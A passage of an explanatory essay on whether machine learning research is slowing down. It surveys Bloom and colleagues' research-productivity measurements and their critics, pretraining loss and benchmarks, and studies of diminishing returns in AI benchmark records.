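# Is research progress in machine learning slowing down?

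## What it would mean for research to slow down

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written out by a programmer, as older software did. Its products include chatbots, translation software, image recognition and most of what people now call artificial intelligence (AI). Economists, AI laboratories and independent testing groups disagree about whether research in the field is slowing down, holding steady or speeding up. Much of the disagreement arises because people use "slow" to make three separate claims.

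People who say research is slowing down may mean that the field advances less each year than it used to. They may mean that it advances less per researcher or per dollar, regardless of the yearly total. Or they may mean that researchers have solved the field's main problems, soon will, or cannot take the field any further. Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false, but commentators often treat evidence for one as if it settled the others.

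### One hundred researchers, then one thousand

Suppose that 100 researchers improve some measurable quantity, such as the number of transistors on a chip, by 10% a year. Twenty years later, 1,000 researchers work on it, and they still improve it by 10% a year. Over those twenty years, the quantity has grown steadily to about 6.7 times its starting level, so progress per year has not slowed.

The cost has changed a great deal. The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, write growth as a product of two terms:

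growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is therefore the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. In the example it falls tenfold, from 0.1 percentage points of growth per researcher to 0.01, or about 11% a year. Growth stayed level only because the number of researchers rose fast enough to cancel the decline.

| | At the start | Twenty years later |
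|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 | 1,000 |
| Level of the quantity | 100 | 673 |
| Growth in the year | 10% | 10% |
| Growth per researcher | 0.1 points | 0.01 points |
| Units gained in the year | 10 | 67 |
| Units gained per researcher | 0.10 | 0.067 |

Even this result is open to argument, as the bottom two rows of the table show. If output is measured in units added instead of percentage growth, each researcher's yearly contribution has fallen by a third, a much smaller decline. Clancy's review of the economic evidence, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, illustrates the dispute with American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, research effort stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. Because yields rose from about 100 bushels to 150, the same gain fell from 1.5% a year to 1.0%. Some economists see this as a constant return on constant effort, while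 Bloom and colleagues see a declining return. They prefer percentages because, in growth theory, living standards rise at a steady percentage rate only if technology does too. They concede that this is a convenient definition, and that a more accurate title for their paper might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

Small changes to the example affect which of the three claims are true. If hiring stops at 1,000 researchers while research productivity keeps falling at the same pace, growth drops to 8.9% in the following year and to about 1% after another twenty, so progress per year falls as well. If productivity instead holds at its new level but funders dismiss half the staff, growth halves to 5%, although each remaining researcher achieves as much as before.

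How many ideas are left is a separate question from how much the next one will cost to find. If some law of physics capped the quantity at 800, the 1,000 researchers would reach the cap in less than two years, with no warning from two decades of smooth growth. If there were no cap, productivity could fall tenfold every twenty years forever, and research would keep getting more expensive without ever being finished. Writing for the economics website VoxEU, Bloom and colleagues compared ideas to oil. Geologists kept forecasting that oil production would peak, and then drillers found deep-sea fields and shale. Plenty of oil remained in the ground, but each new source cost more to reach.

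### Effort and output

The example assumed that someone could count both the researchers and the improvement. Counting the researchers is easier. Research effort consists of people's time, money, computing power and, now, the work of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Nearly all of it is recorded in payrolls or invoices and can be converted into money.

Economists use that fact to build a common unit, the effective number of researchers, which is total research spending divided by a scientist's wage. In Clancy's example, an industry that spends $20 million on research when scientists earn $20,000 has 1,000 effective researchers. If it later spends $80 million when they earn $80,000, it still has 1,000. The figure is larger than the real headcount because part of the money buys equipment. In machine learning, this measure counts a laboratory's spending on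 computing as well as salaries, so a laboratory can multiply its research effort without hiring anybody.

Research output is what research adds to knowledge or capability, and there is no unit for measuring it. Bloom and colleagues call "What are the units of ideas?" a troublesome question. People who need a number tend to count intermediate products such as papers, code and experiments, but these can increase without a matching increase in knowledge. In *How much has discovery accelerated?*, Cunningham and Rush (2026) report that the number of combinatorics papers posted to the main preprint server rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but they say this increase can't be used as an index of discoveries.

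Counting code has the same problem. The AI company Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day to their shared projects as before AI. In a piece listed among METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa of the testing organisation METR estimated that, under standard economic assumptions, this would imply that coding agents had raised a researcher's productivity somewhat more than twofold, rather than eightfold.

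### What people measure in machine learning

A machine learning model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training sets the weights, and Greene (2026) describes the steps in *Compression and Intelligence*. The weights start at random. The training program feeds in a sequence of text, and the model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. The program then computes a loss, which measures how poorly those probabilities fit the real text, and adjusts the weights to make the real text more likely. After many repetitions, the model can also predict text that was not in its training data.

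Researchers call this long opening stage pretraining, and the model's average error on unseen text is its pretraining loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The error on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that word after reading the first three. A probability of 50% gives 0.69, 10% gives 2.30 and 1% gives 4.61. Averaging these values over all the tokens of a test text gives the loss, and lower is better. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, equivalent to guessing at random between two tokens. Greene shows that with logarithms to base 2, the loss is the number of bits per token that a compression program would need to store the text using the model's predictions, which is why some researchers describe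 language models as compressors.

A loss figure means little unless we know what text the model was tested on. Cotra and Denain (2026) point out in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI tests its models on its own unpublished code. Laboratories also split text into tokens differently, which makes their figures hard to compare, as the blog Don't Worry About the Vase noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

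Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of that report. A machine performing a million billion operations a second would need about 3,000 years to do that many, but laboratories finish in months by running thousands of chips in parallel.

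A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. One of the best known is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. According to the newsletter Understanding AI's history of MMLU scores, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, scored 32.4%, where guessing would earn 25%. GPT-3 led with 43.9% when MMLU appeared in 2020, and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. Scores then rose to 88.7% in 2024 and 90.2% in 2025. The gains shrank after 2023 because models were nearing the highest score the test allows, not because progress in AI collapsed. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. A flattening curve on a single benchmark is therefore poor evidence that research has slowed, and even weaker evidence that the field is near its end.

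### Why a score can rise

A rising score needs equally careful interpretation, because a laboratory can raise one in several ways. It can use more compute for a larger model or a longer training run, or it can collect more or better text. Its researchers can also find a method that reaches the old score with less compute, which is a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Most people mean new methods when they speak of research progress, but they can't tell from the score alone whether a new method or a larger budget raised it. A laboratory that needs ten times the compute to get the same yearly improvement as before is in the same position as the 1,000 researchers above.

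In practice the causes overlap. Raschka mentions deciding how much computer code to include in the training text. That changes the data, and finding the right proportion is also research.

Some gains do not show up in pretraining loss. After pretraining, laboratories use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training program strengthens whatever earned a reward. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, looked for the same effect in models whose weights anyone can download.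 Among those trained to reason at length, capability at a fixed loss rose at about half the rate (plausible range 35% to 75%) at which the best open models were improving overall. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading laboratories' closed models. If it does, tracking only the loss would miss a large part of the progress.

### Who disagrees, and about what

Economists of innovation mostly study how much research effort progress takes. Bloom and colleagues found research productivity falling nearly everywhere they looked, and Clancy's review finds few exceptions. Neither concludes that technology must stagnate, since societies have so far made up for at least part of the loss by putting more effort into research.

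Groups that test AI models mostly study progress per year, and they find that it is rising. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, including Epoch AI's own index of many benchmarks and METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. Epoch AI warned that these three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

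Scientists at the AI labs have data that outsiders rarely see, and they work for companies that benefit from a reputation for fast progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats training better compressors as the key to progress in AI. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of new training methods could come as early as 2027. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, values loss as a research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits on AI development.

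Sceptics make different arguments. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found that AI papers were becoming more numerous and more alike, while papers in general did not seem to contain more results. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the possibility that the apparent speed-up of 2024 is an artefact shared by the indices that show it. On LessWrong, gw (2026) accepts in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI's loss fell sharply in 2026, but suggests that the fall came from two years of ordinary human research arriving at once, followed by larger training runs.

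Economists and evaluators contradict each other less than they seem to. If a laboratory doubles its yearly progress while quadrupling its effort, an evaluator can correctly report that progress has accelerated, and an economist can correctly report that research productivity has halved. The real disagreements are about what counts as output, how much of the gain comes from ideas and how much from compute and data, and whether AI can itself supply enough research effort to outpace falling returns. On this last point, Bloom and colleagues acknowledged in VoxEU that they could be wrong, and that researchers might be in an unusually difficult period that will soon end. They still thought history was the safer guide, and they read it as showing that research effort has to keep growing steeply just to maintain the current rate of progress.

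## The case that new ideas cost more to find, and the replies to it

The belief that research effort must keep growing just to hold progress steady rests largely on measurements by four economists, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They circulated the work as a draft in 2017 and published it in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. They challenged an assumption in the growth models most economists then used, that research productivity never changes. Under that assumption, a fixed number of researchers can produce the same percentage growth forever, and doubling their number would permanently double the growth rate.

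To test this assumption, Bloom and colleagues used their equation to calculate research productivity in several fields. If the assumption held, productivity in each field would stay the same from decade to decade.

### Eighteen times the researchers for the same doubling

They converted spending on research and development (R&D) into effective researchers by dividing it by a wage, the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. Dividing by consumer prices would have biased the test, because wages rise faster than prices in a growing economy, so effort would seem to increase even if the number of researchers stayed the same. Using wages also roughly corrects for talent. If a company runs out of brilliant applicants and hires ordinary ones on lower salaries, each of them adds less to the total.

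The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or grows roughly 35% a year with continuous compounding. The paper adds up the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers and converts the total into an equivalent number of researchers. Between 1971 and 2014, this measure of research effort rose 18-fold while the growth rate of transistor counts stayed about the same. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, halving roughly every ten years.

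The estimated increase in research effort depends on whose research counts. Semiconductors accounted for 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8% by 2010, so much of its later budget may have had nothing to do with transistors. When the economists weighted each firm's spending by its share of semiconductor patents, the estimated increase fell to eightfold. A broader count gave a 26-fold increase. Intel alone would have given 347-fold, mostly because it was tiny in 1971, so the economists took care to include early firms that have since faded, such as Fairchild.

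They repeated the exercise for crops, medicine, public companies and the whole American economy.

| Measure of output | Years | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | fell 18-fold | 10 |
| Corn yield, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | fell 52-fold | 7 |
| Corn yield, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | fell 12-fold | 11 |
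| Cotton yield, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | rose 1.7-fold | – |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | fell 5-fold | 20 |
| Years of life saved, heart disease trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | fell 25-fold | 10 |
| Sales of public companies | three decades | 3.8-fold | fell 9-fold | 6 |
| US total factor productivity | 1930–2015 | 23-fold | fell 41-fold | 13 |

Cotton is the only exception in the table, and it disappears if you count research on seeds alone.

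Nobody records research spending on individual diseases well, so the economists measured effort by the number of published clinical trials. For breast cancer, the years of life saved per trial publication rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, when each publication was associated with about 16 years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006 the figure had fallen below one. The economists concluded that in some areas ideas may get easier to find before they get harder. A young field could spend years in the period when ideas are getting easier to find.

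Total factor productivity, in the last row, is the part of economic growth that extra workers and machinery do not explain, and economists often treat it as a measure of technology. It grew 1.82% a year in the 1930s and about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014, while research effort rose 23-fold. This row is the source of the paper's most quoted sentence, that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep the same rate of growth.

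Chips seem to do worse than the economy as a whole, since their research productivity halves in ten years instead of thirteen. In fact they do far better for the distance covered. Bloom and colleagues also fit an equation in which research becomes less productive as the technology advances:

growth rate = α × A^(−β) × number of researchers

Here A is the level the technology has reached, α is a constant, and β measures how sharply returns diminish. If β is zero, ideas never get harder to find. The estimate of β is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth in A. For chips that is 7% over 35%, or 0.2, and for the whole economy it is 3.4. So each doubling of transistor density made chip researchers about 13% less productive, whereas a doubling of the economy's total factor productivity would leave its researchers about a tenth as productive. Chip research productivity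 fell quickly because transistor density doubled about twenty times in 43 years. A field's research productivity can therefore fall steeply each year because its technology is improving fast.

### Why ideas might cost more

One explanation is that people find the easy things first, so later discoveries take more work even when the researchers are just as able. A German alchemist discovered phosphorus in the seventeenth century by boiling down urine. Making element 117 took a reactor in Tennessee, a particle accelerator in Russia and an international team, and the atoms lasted a fraction of a second.

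Another explanation is the time it takes to learn what is already known. Benjamin Jones (a different economist from Charles Jones) made this argument in *The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man* (2009). As knowledge accumulates, newcomers must study longer to reach the edge of their field, and they master a narrower part of it. According to Bloom and colleagues, Jones found that inventors were getting older when they filed their first patent and that research teams were getting larger, as one would expect. How much this slows growth is less clear, because Jones links these trends to the wider economy through a model, not data. This explanation is more hopeful than the first, because nobody can discover phosphorus again but better teaching or tools could shorten the training researchers need.

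Bloom and colleagues mention more mundane possibilities. Researchers may duplicate each other's work when a field gets crowded. Established companies may spend more on defending their market position, which counts as R&D but adds little to technology.

Equipment may matter as well. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2022) estimated the research equipment and other capital in use in the United States from 1968 to 2019. They found that laboratories can't easily substitute equipment for people, or people for equipment. After accounting for capital, they found that the productivity of research workers rose by about 1% a year. If they are right, some of the apparent decline in researchers' productivity is due to a shortage of equipment and other capital.

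Basic science shows a similar pattern, although it is harder to measure. In 2018, Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field and choose the more important one. Physicists favoured discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s, the period of quantum mechanics, over those of later decades. In chemistry and medicine, later discoveries did slightly better. Collison and Nielsen concluded that science was producing its most important breakthroughs at a nearly constant rate, despite an enormous increase in people and money.

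The Nobel committees award about the same number of prizes every year, however much science is done, so the survey compares only the best work of each period and can't show whether there was more good work overall. The importance of older discoveries has also had longer to become clear. Still, if each new scientist had the same chance of a great discovery as earlier ones, a twentyfold increase in scientists should have noticeably raised the standard of the best work. In physics, the respondents thought that standard had fallen.

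### Should anyone have expected otherwise?

A common response is that it was never plausible for progress to rise in step with the number of researchers, so no one should be alarmed that it didn't. By the economists' own figures, if research productivity had stayed at its 1930s level, a 23-fold rise in effort would have lifted productivity growth from 1.82% a year to about 42%, enough to double living standards every two years. Similarly, life expectancy at age 65 has risen by 0.9 years per decade since 1950. If that gain had grown as fast as the number of heart disease trials, life expectancy at 65 would now be rising by more than two years every year.

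This is a good argument against reading the paper as evidence that scientists have become lazy or universities have broken down. Bad institutions may well have slowed research, but the figures would look much the same if they hadn't. The argument gives no reason to doubt the measurements. It also doesn't defend the growth models the economists were criticizing, which did predict that more researchers would bring proportionally faster growth. Paul Romer, who won a Nobel prize for the most famous of those models, conceded in a 2018 interview that Charles Jones was right to add some kind of diminishing returns.

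If falling research productivity is normal, finding it in a particular field is weak evidence that the field is close to its end. Chip research was already getting harder in the 1970s, but the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling for about forty more years.

### Bushels or percentages

The arithmetic above measures progress in percentages, a choice critics also dispute. Clancy's corn yields were one example. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, give a clearer, hypothetical example with wheat. The number of researchers stays the same for forty years. Yields start at 100 bushels an acre and grow by 3% in the first year, and the growth rate then falls gradually to 2%.

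| | 1970 | 2010 | Change in output per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | same | same | |
| Yield growth, in percent | 3% | 2% | down 33% |
| Yield growth, in bushels per acre | 3.0 | 5.4 | up 80% |

Ideas for improving wheat became harder to find if progress is measured in percentages, but researchers became nearly twice as productive if it is measured in bushels.

The gap is even wider for chips. The number of transistors added to a chip each year was over a million times higher in 2014 than in 1971, so if an idea adds a fixed number of transistors, each researcher became about 64,000 times more productive. If an idea adds a fixed percentage, each became 18 times less productive.

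Guzey and colleagues argue that you can't pick between these without studying how ideas work in the field. Some improvements are naturally percentages. A circuit design that needs 10% fewer components fits about 11% more transistors onto a chip, whether the chip holds a thousand or a billion. Other improvements are closer to fixed amounts. If taller, richer wheat attracts more pests, each new variety might add the same few bushels no matter how high yields already are. Equitable Growth, an economic research group, raised a similar doubt in its *Should-Read* note on the paper, asking why the benchmark should be a comparison of researcher numbers with percentage growth.

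In a reply that Guzey and colleagues printed with their essay, the four economists stood by their reasons for using percentages and said linear growth strengthens their case. If adding the same number of bushels every year takes exponentially more research, adding the same percentage must be even harder.

The importance of the unit varies by case, and the critics overstate it a little. Clancy's corn example covers a period of roughly level research effort, so its result depends entirely on the unit. Over the longer period that Bloom and colleagues studied, corn yields about doubled, and switching from percentages to bushels changes the result by a factor of about two. Research effort on corn seed rose 23-fold over the same years. Even in bushels, output per researcher fell more than twentyfold, or about sixfold if research on crop protection is included. For chips, the technology itself improved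 a millionfold, so the choice of unit matters more than anything else, and the 18-fold fall makes sense only as a measure of how much more research it takes to keep density doubling every two years.

### Objections to the data

Guzey and colleagues also object to how the economists measured output. Bloom and colleagues used percentages for crops and chips but years of life for medicine, reasoning that life expectancy has historically risen in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues point out that if you always choose the unit in which past progress looks steady, output will always look steady, and any increase in researchers will look like a fall in productivity, however well the researchers have done. They calculate that medical research productivity would have fallen about 1.9-fold between 1975 and 2006 if output were measured in percentages. It would have risen 1.2-fold if each extra year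 of life takes more ideas than the last, an assumption they find more reasonable.

Their most damaging objection is that total factor productivity is a poor measure of technological progress. The American figure fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose 16% and life expectancy rose 2.6 years. With that decline, the economists' equation gives a negative research productivity, which would mean that research had reduced knowledge. Italy's total factor productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its income per person had doubled. The statistic reflects recessions, bad management and misallocated capital as well as technology, and it largely misses free products such as Wikipedia.

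That makes the 13-year halving time hard to trust as a precise number, but the decline itself is easier to trust. If official statistics were accurate in the 1930s but missed nine-tenths of innovation in the 2000s, technology would really have been improving by 10% a year in the 2000s instead of 1%. Research productivity would still have fallen about fourfold since the 1930s, because effort grew so much. Unmeasured progress would have to be around 40% a year to remove the decline altogether.

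To show how much the 18-fold result for chips depends on assumptions, Guzey and colleagues also tried to eliminate it. They began with the eightfold figure that the economists themselves had published. They then supposed that half the remaining semiconductor research concerned other devices, such as sensors and solar cells, which left a fourfold increase. Supposing next that the typical chip researcher had become a quarter as productive, because the most gifted people had gone to software companies, removed the rest of the increase. A last assumption, that ageing companies had become half as good at turning ideas into products, made it look as if ideas had become easier to find.

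Evidence supports some of these adjustments. On the economists' broad measure, Qualcomm, Broadcom and Nvidia together accounted for about 102,000 of the researchers working on Moore's law in 2014, although all three design chips and pay other companies to manufacture them. Wages also seem a poor guide to talent. In 1976, the year he co-founded Apple, Steve Wozniak earned $25,000 a year as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, barely a fifth more than the average male graduate.

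But the talent adjustment accounts for most of the reduction after the first step, and its size is a guess. Guzey and colleagues themselves call it implausible that the effort needed for each doubling stayed constant. The economists made the same point in their reply, asking whether anyone really believed that the number of researchers of equal quality working on Moore's law was the same in 2005 as in 1975. The exercise does show that "18 times" could easily be eight or four.

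A study of a single industry can also miss progress that comes from outside it. Research on vacuum tubes presumably ran into falling returns before transistors replaced them, and a study of vacuum tubes would have missed the transistor. Bloom and colleagues knew this, so they turned to the whole economy, which meant using the troublesome statistic above.

### Counting patents instead

Some newer studies avoid the problem by measuring ideas separately from economic growth. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, brought them to a wider audience with an example from farming. If researchers kept producing better seeds but farmers didn't hear about them or thought them too risky to plant, yields would stagnate, and Bloom and colleagues' method would wrongly show researchers becoming less productive.

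The main study behind the essay is *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in April 2025. It matched American patents to confidential census records covering every private US business with employees, from 1977 onwards. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose to roughly 1.5 times their starting level by the 2010s. Since wages rose faster than prices, the increase in patents per effective researcher would have been larger.

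They also followed individual firms over time. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its R&D spending by 10% went on to obtain about 2.5% more patents, and by the 2010s the increase was about 4.6%. Finally, they tested whether firms were obtaining fewer patents than before for the same R&D spending. They ran 18 versions of this test with different measures of spending and patents, and only two showed a clear long-run decline.

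Fort and colleagues can explain why earlier economists saw patents per dollar fall. Among companies listed on the stock market, patents per dollar were lower at the end of the period than at the start. But listed companies hold a shrinking share of American patents, and manufacturers' share fell from more than 70% to 30% by the 2010s. A study of only big industrial firms would therefore have missed a growing share of invention.

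Patent counts can include many trivial patents, so the researchers also counted breakthroughs, using a method from Bryan Kelly and colleagues' *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2021). A patent scores highly if its wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, which suggests that others built on it. Patents for the telephone and frozen food score highly. Asterisk, using the version that Fort and colleagues released in 2025, reported that firms were producing three times as many breakthroughs per dollar as in 1977. The 2026 version is less favourable: breakthroughs per dollar surged with personal computers and the internet, then dropped sharply, and ended the period somewhat above where they began. That looks more like a burst of discovery in one area than steady improvement, and Fort and colleagues note that the later slowdown fits the theory that individual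 fields run out of new ideas as they mature.

Bloom and Fort can both be right, because they measure research productivity differently. Suppose 100 researchers start with a stock of 1,000 ideas and each add one in a year, so the stock grows by 10%. Later, 1,000 researchers start with 10,000 ideas and each add one, and the stock again grows by 10%. Fort's measure, ideas per unit of effort, is unchanged, while Bloom's, percentage growth per researcher, has fallen to a tenth of its earlier level. The earlier argument about bushels of corn involved the same difference, which here applies to patents. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that more patents from more R&D need not mean a faster growth rate of patents. They add that the national stock of patents has been growing faster, which counts against a steady decline. But R&D spending roughly tripled over their period, so the growth rate would also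 have had to triple for Bloom's ratio to hold steady.

Patents are an imperfect count of new ideas. Companies keep many inventions secret, and Fort and colleagues accept that the ideas that matter most for growth might be among those nobody patents. But their study does rule out, at least for patentable inventions, the possibility that a research dollar buys fewer new ideas every decade.

### Blaming the market

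If firms invent as well as ever, something else must be holding growth back, and Asterisk blames markets. It cites Ryan Decker and colleagues' *Declining Dynamism, Allocative Efficiency, and the Productivity Slowdown* (2017), which found that the average firm's productivity was growing as fast as before but that less productive firms were gaining customers at the expense of more productive ones. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates, in *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?* (2020), trace most of the problem to lagging firms that no longer catch up with the leaders. The stock market also seems to value patents less. Asterisk reports that Fort and colleagues found a fall in the value of the average patent, using Leonid Kogan and colleagues' method, which looks at how far a company's share price moves when it wins a patent. According to the essay, nobody yet knows why markets stopped rewarding good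 ideas.

Fort and colleagues are more cautious about the cause. They found that a firm's patents are still associated with higher sales per worker, and that this link was strongest in the most recent years. Growth from other sources weakened after the early 2000s, and one possible reason they give is that firms now learn less from each other's inventions.

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They studied American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 and estimated that an extra dollar of accumulated research brought in about twice as much as it had in the 1970s. They also ask why, if research productivity were falling by 8% to 10% a year inside companies, managers hadn't noticed and cut their budgets. They explain slow growth by arguing that successful research increasingly makes rivals' products obsolete. When Apple and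 Google produced better smartphones, Nokia's work on cheap ones lost its value. A company can therefore earn a high return while the economy gains much less, because part of the company's profit comes at a competitor's expense.

These accounts may well explain why growth has slowed since the 1970s, but they explain little of the fall in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues calculated that research productivity in the United States fell 41-fold. The slowdown in growth contributes less than a factor of two to that fall, and the rest comes from a 23-fold increase in research that did not make growth any faster. A healthier market might restore the growth rates of the 1950s, but no one in this debate suggests that it would bring growth of 40% a year.

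### Costlier ideas and stagnation

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, argues in *Draft for comment* that ideas can get harder to find without progress slowing down. He thinks readers outside economics have misunderstood Bloom and colleagues' paper, which many people took as a prediction of stagnation. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, another post on the same forum, explains the reasoning. Ideas get harder to find, but people also get better at finding them, because there are more researchers and they have better tools. The pace of progress depends on which effect is stronger. Growth has slowed over the past fifty years but has sped up over the whole of human history, so for most of that time people's ability to find ideas must have grown faster than the difficulty of finding them.

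The economists' own equation leads to a similar conclusion. In the long run, the growth rate equals the growth rate of research effort divided by β. American research effort grew by about 4.3% a year, so with β at 3.4, growth is roughly 1.3% a year. If effort grew twice as fast, growth would eventually double. If effort stopped growing, progress would gradually slow towards zero, even if every existing researcher kept working. So stagnation follows only if the supply of researchers, money and equipment stops expanding. Bloom and colleagues worry about that, and suggest that slower growth in research may already be one reason for recent weak productivity figures.

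The dispute also affects what people should expect from AI systems that do research. According to the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, Bloom's account implies that a large supply of artificial researchers is exactly what the economy needs, since it would make up for lower gains per researcher. If Fort and colleagues are right, the extra ideas could get stuck on their way to market. (The group employs one of Fort's co-authors, Nathan Goldschlag.)

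The market matters less within machine learning, because a new training method can raise a model's test score as soon as someone tries it, whether or not any customer pays for the result. This let Tamay Besiroglu apply Bloom and colleagues' method to the field using the models' performance.

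## Whether machine learning shows the same falling returns

In his study, a master's thesis finished in 2020, Besiroglu measured output with 93 benchmarks and effort by the number of different people who had published papers on each topic. He then used a statistical model to estimate how much progress each researcher produced. Clancy describes the results in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*. In computer vision, which had 56 measures of its own, the number of researchers grew about tenfold but models did not improve any faster. If the pace stayed the same, each researcher's contribution fell by about nine-tenths. Language processing and machine learning on graphs (networks of linked items, such as the atoms in a molecule) showed the same pattern.

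Counting authors is a rough way to measure research effort. It leaves out computing power, which grew much faster than the number of authors, so productivity may have fallen further than the thesis suggests. But it may also overstate effort, because a fashionable field attracts newcomers, and someone with one minor paper counts as much as the inventor of a major method. The benchmarks are an imperfect measure of progress too, since gains shrink as scores near the maximum. The thesis also covers only published work, and Besiroglu finished it before large language models came to dominate the field.

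### Each new record is smaller than the last

Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, studied records without trying to count researchers. Most benchmarks have seen too few records to reveal a pattern, so they began with video-game speedruns, in which players compete to finish a game in the shortest time. They collected 1,731 world records in 25 categories and found that the improvements shrink in a regular way:

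size of the nth improvement ≈ c × n^b

Here c is the typical size of the first improvement and b measures how quickly later ones shrink. For the games, b averaged about −0.93, which makes the tenth improvement about 12% as large as the first. For machine learning, using benchmark results up to November 2021, b was about −0.57, which makes the tenth improvement about 27% as large as the first. The machine learning improvements were measured on a scale where cutting a model's error rate from 2% to 1% counts about as much as cutting it from 20% to 11%, so that progress near the top of a test would not look negligible.

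They tested the equation by hiding the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and trying to predict it. Their average error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no improvement. An equation in which improvements shrink by a fixed percentage each time did almost as well, at 10.8%. The benchmarks clearly show diminishing returns, but the data aren't enough to determine the exact shape of the decline.

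The value of b also indicates whether a field is approaching a limit. If b is below −1, the improvements shrink so fast that their total is finite and the record levels off, whereas if b is above −1, the total grows without bound. For the games, b was too close to −1 to tell which case applied. For machine learning it was well above −1, so Erdil and Sevilla concluded that the benchmarks were far from their limits. They still expected an eventual slowdown, since most tests contain some errors that no model can avoid. MMLU scores have since flattened in this way, which shows how hard it is to predict a limit from a trend before models get near it.

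In this model, roughly one improvement in fifty should be about ten times the size of recent ones. No benchmark in the collection had more than 13 improvements, so someone watching a single benchmark would probably never see such a jump. Across all 1,552 improvements, though, there should be about thirty. A sudden leap on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the whole field has sped up.

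Smaller improvements don't necessarily mean that researchers are less productive, because ten small gains in a year can add up to more than a single large one. The time between records is some evidence of whether productivity is falling. If every attempt were a random draw from the same pool, a record in the top 10% would stand for about ten more attempts, and the next, in about the top 5%, for about twenty. With a fixed number of attempts per year, the wait between records would grow exponentially.

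Erdil and Sevilla found that the waits between records stayed about the same or lengthened slowly. One explanation is that the number of attempts was also growing exponentially, so rising effort hid falling returns. The other is that researchers learn from earlier attempts, so random draws are a bad description of research. Erdil and Sevilla lean towards the second explanation, but the records alone can't rule out the first.

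### Bigger teams and longer reference lists

Benjamin Jones's burden of knowledge theory predicts that research gets harder as there is more to learn. If this is happening in machine learning, papers should need more authors and cite more earlier work. In a sample of 5,186 papers from twelve long-running AI journals and conferences, the average numbers of authors and references both grew between 1983 and 2023. Both grew faster among 1,422 prominent preprints from 2012 onwards.

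These trends fit the theory, but they would also appear if nothing had become harder to learn. Universities expect graduate students to publish more than they used to, and joining several teams is an easy way to do that. Reviewers may demand more citations. Senior researchers, who tend to have more collaborators, may be writing a larger share of the papers. Jones had better evidence for inventors because he also knew their ages. A similar test for machine learning would need authors' ages at their first paper and some measure of how narrowly they specialise. That test would still measure how much effort it takes to become a researcher, not what researchers go on to achieve.

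### How steeply returns fall

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, replaced benchmark scores with efficiency, which has no fixed top mark. They also added an exponent to the equation that Bloom and colleagues had used:

growth rate = θ × A^(−β) × (research effort)^λ

θ is a constant, A is the level of efficiency already reached, and β again measures how sharply returns diminish. The new exponent, λ, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the pace.

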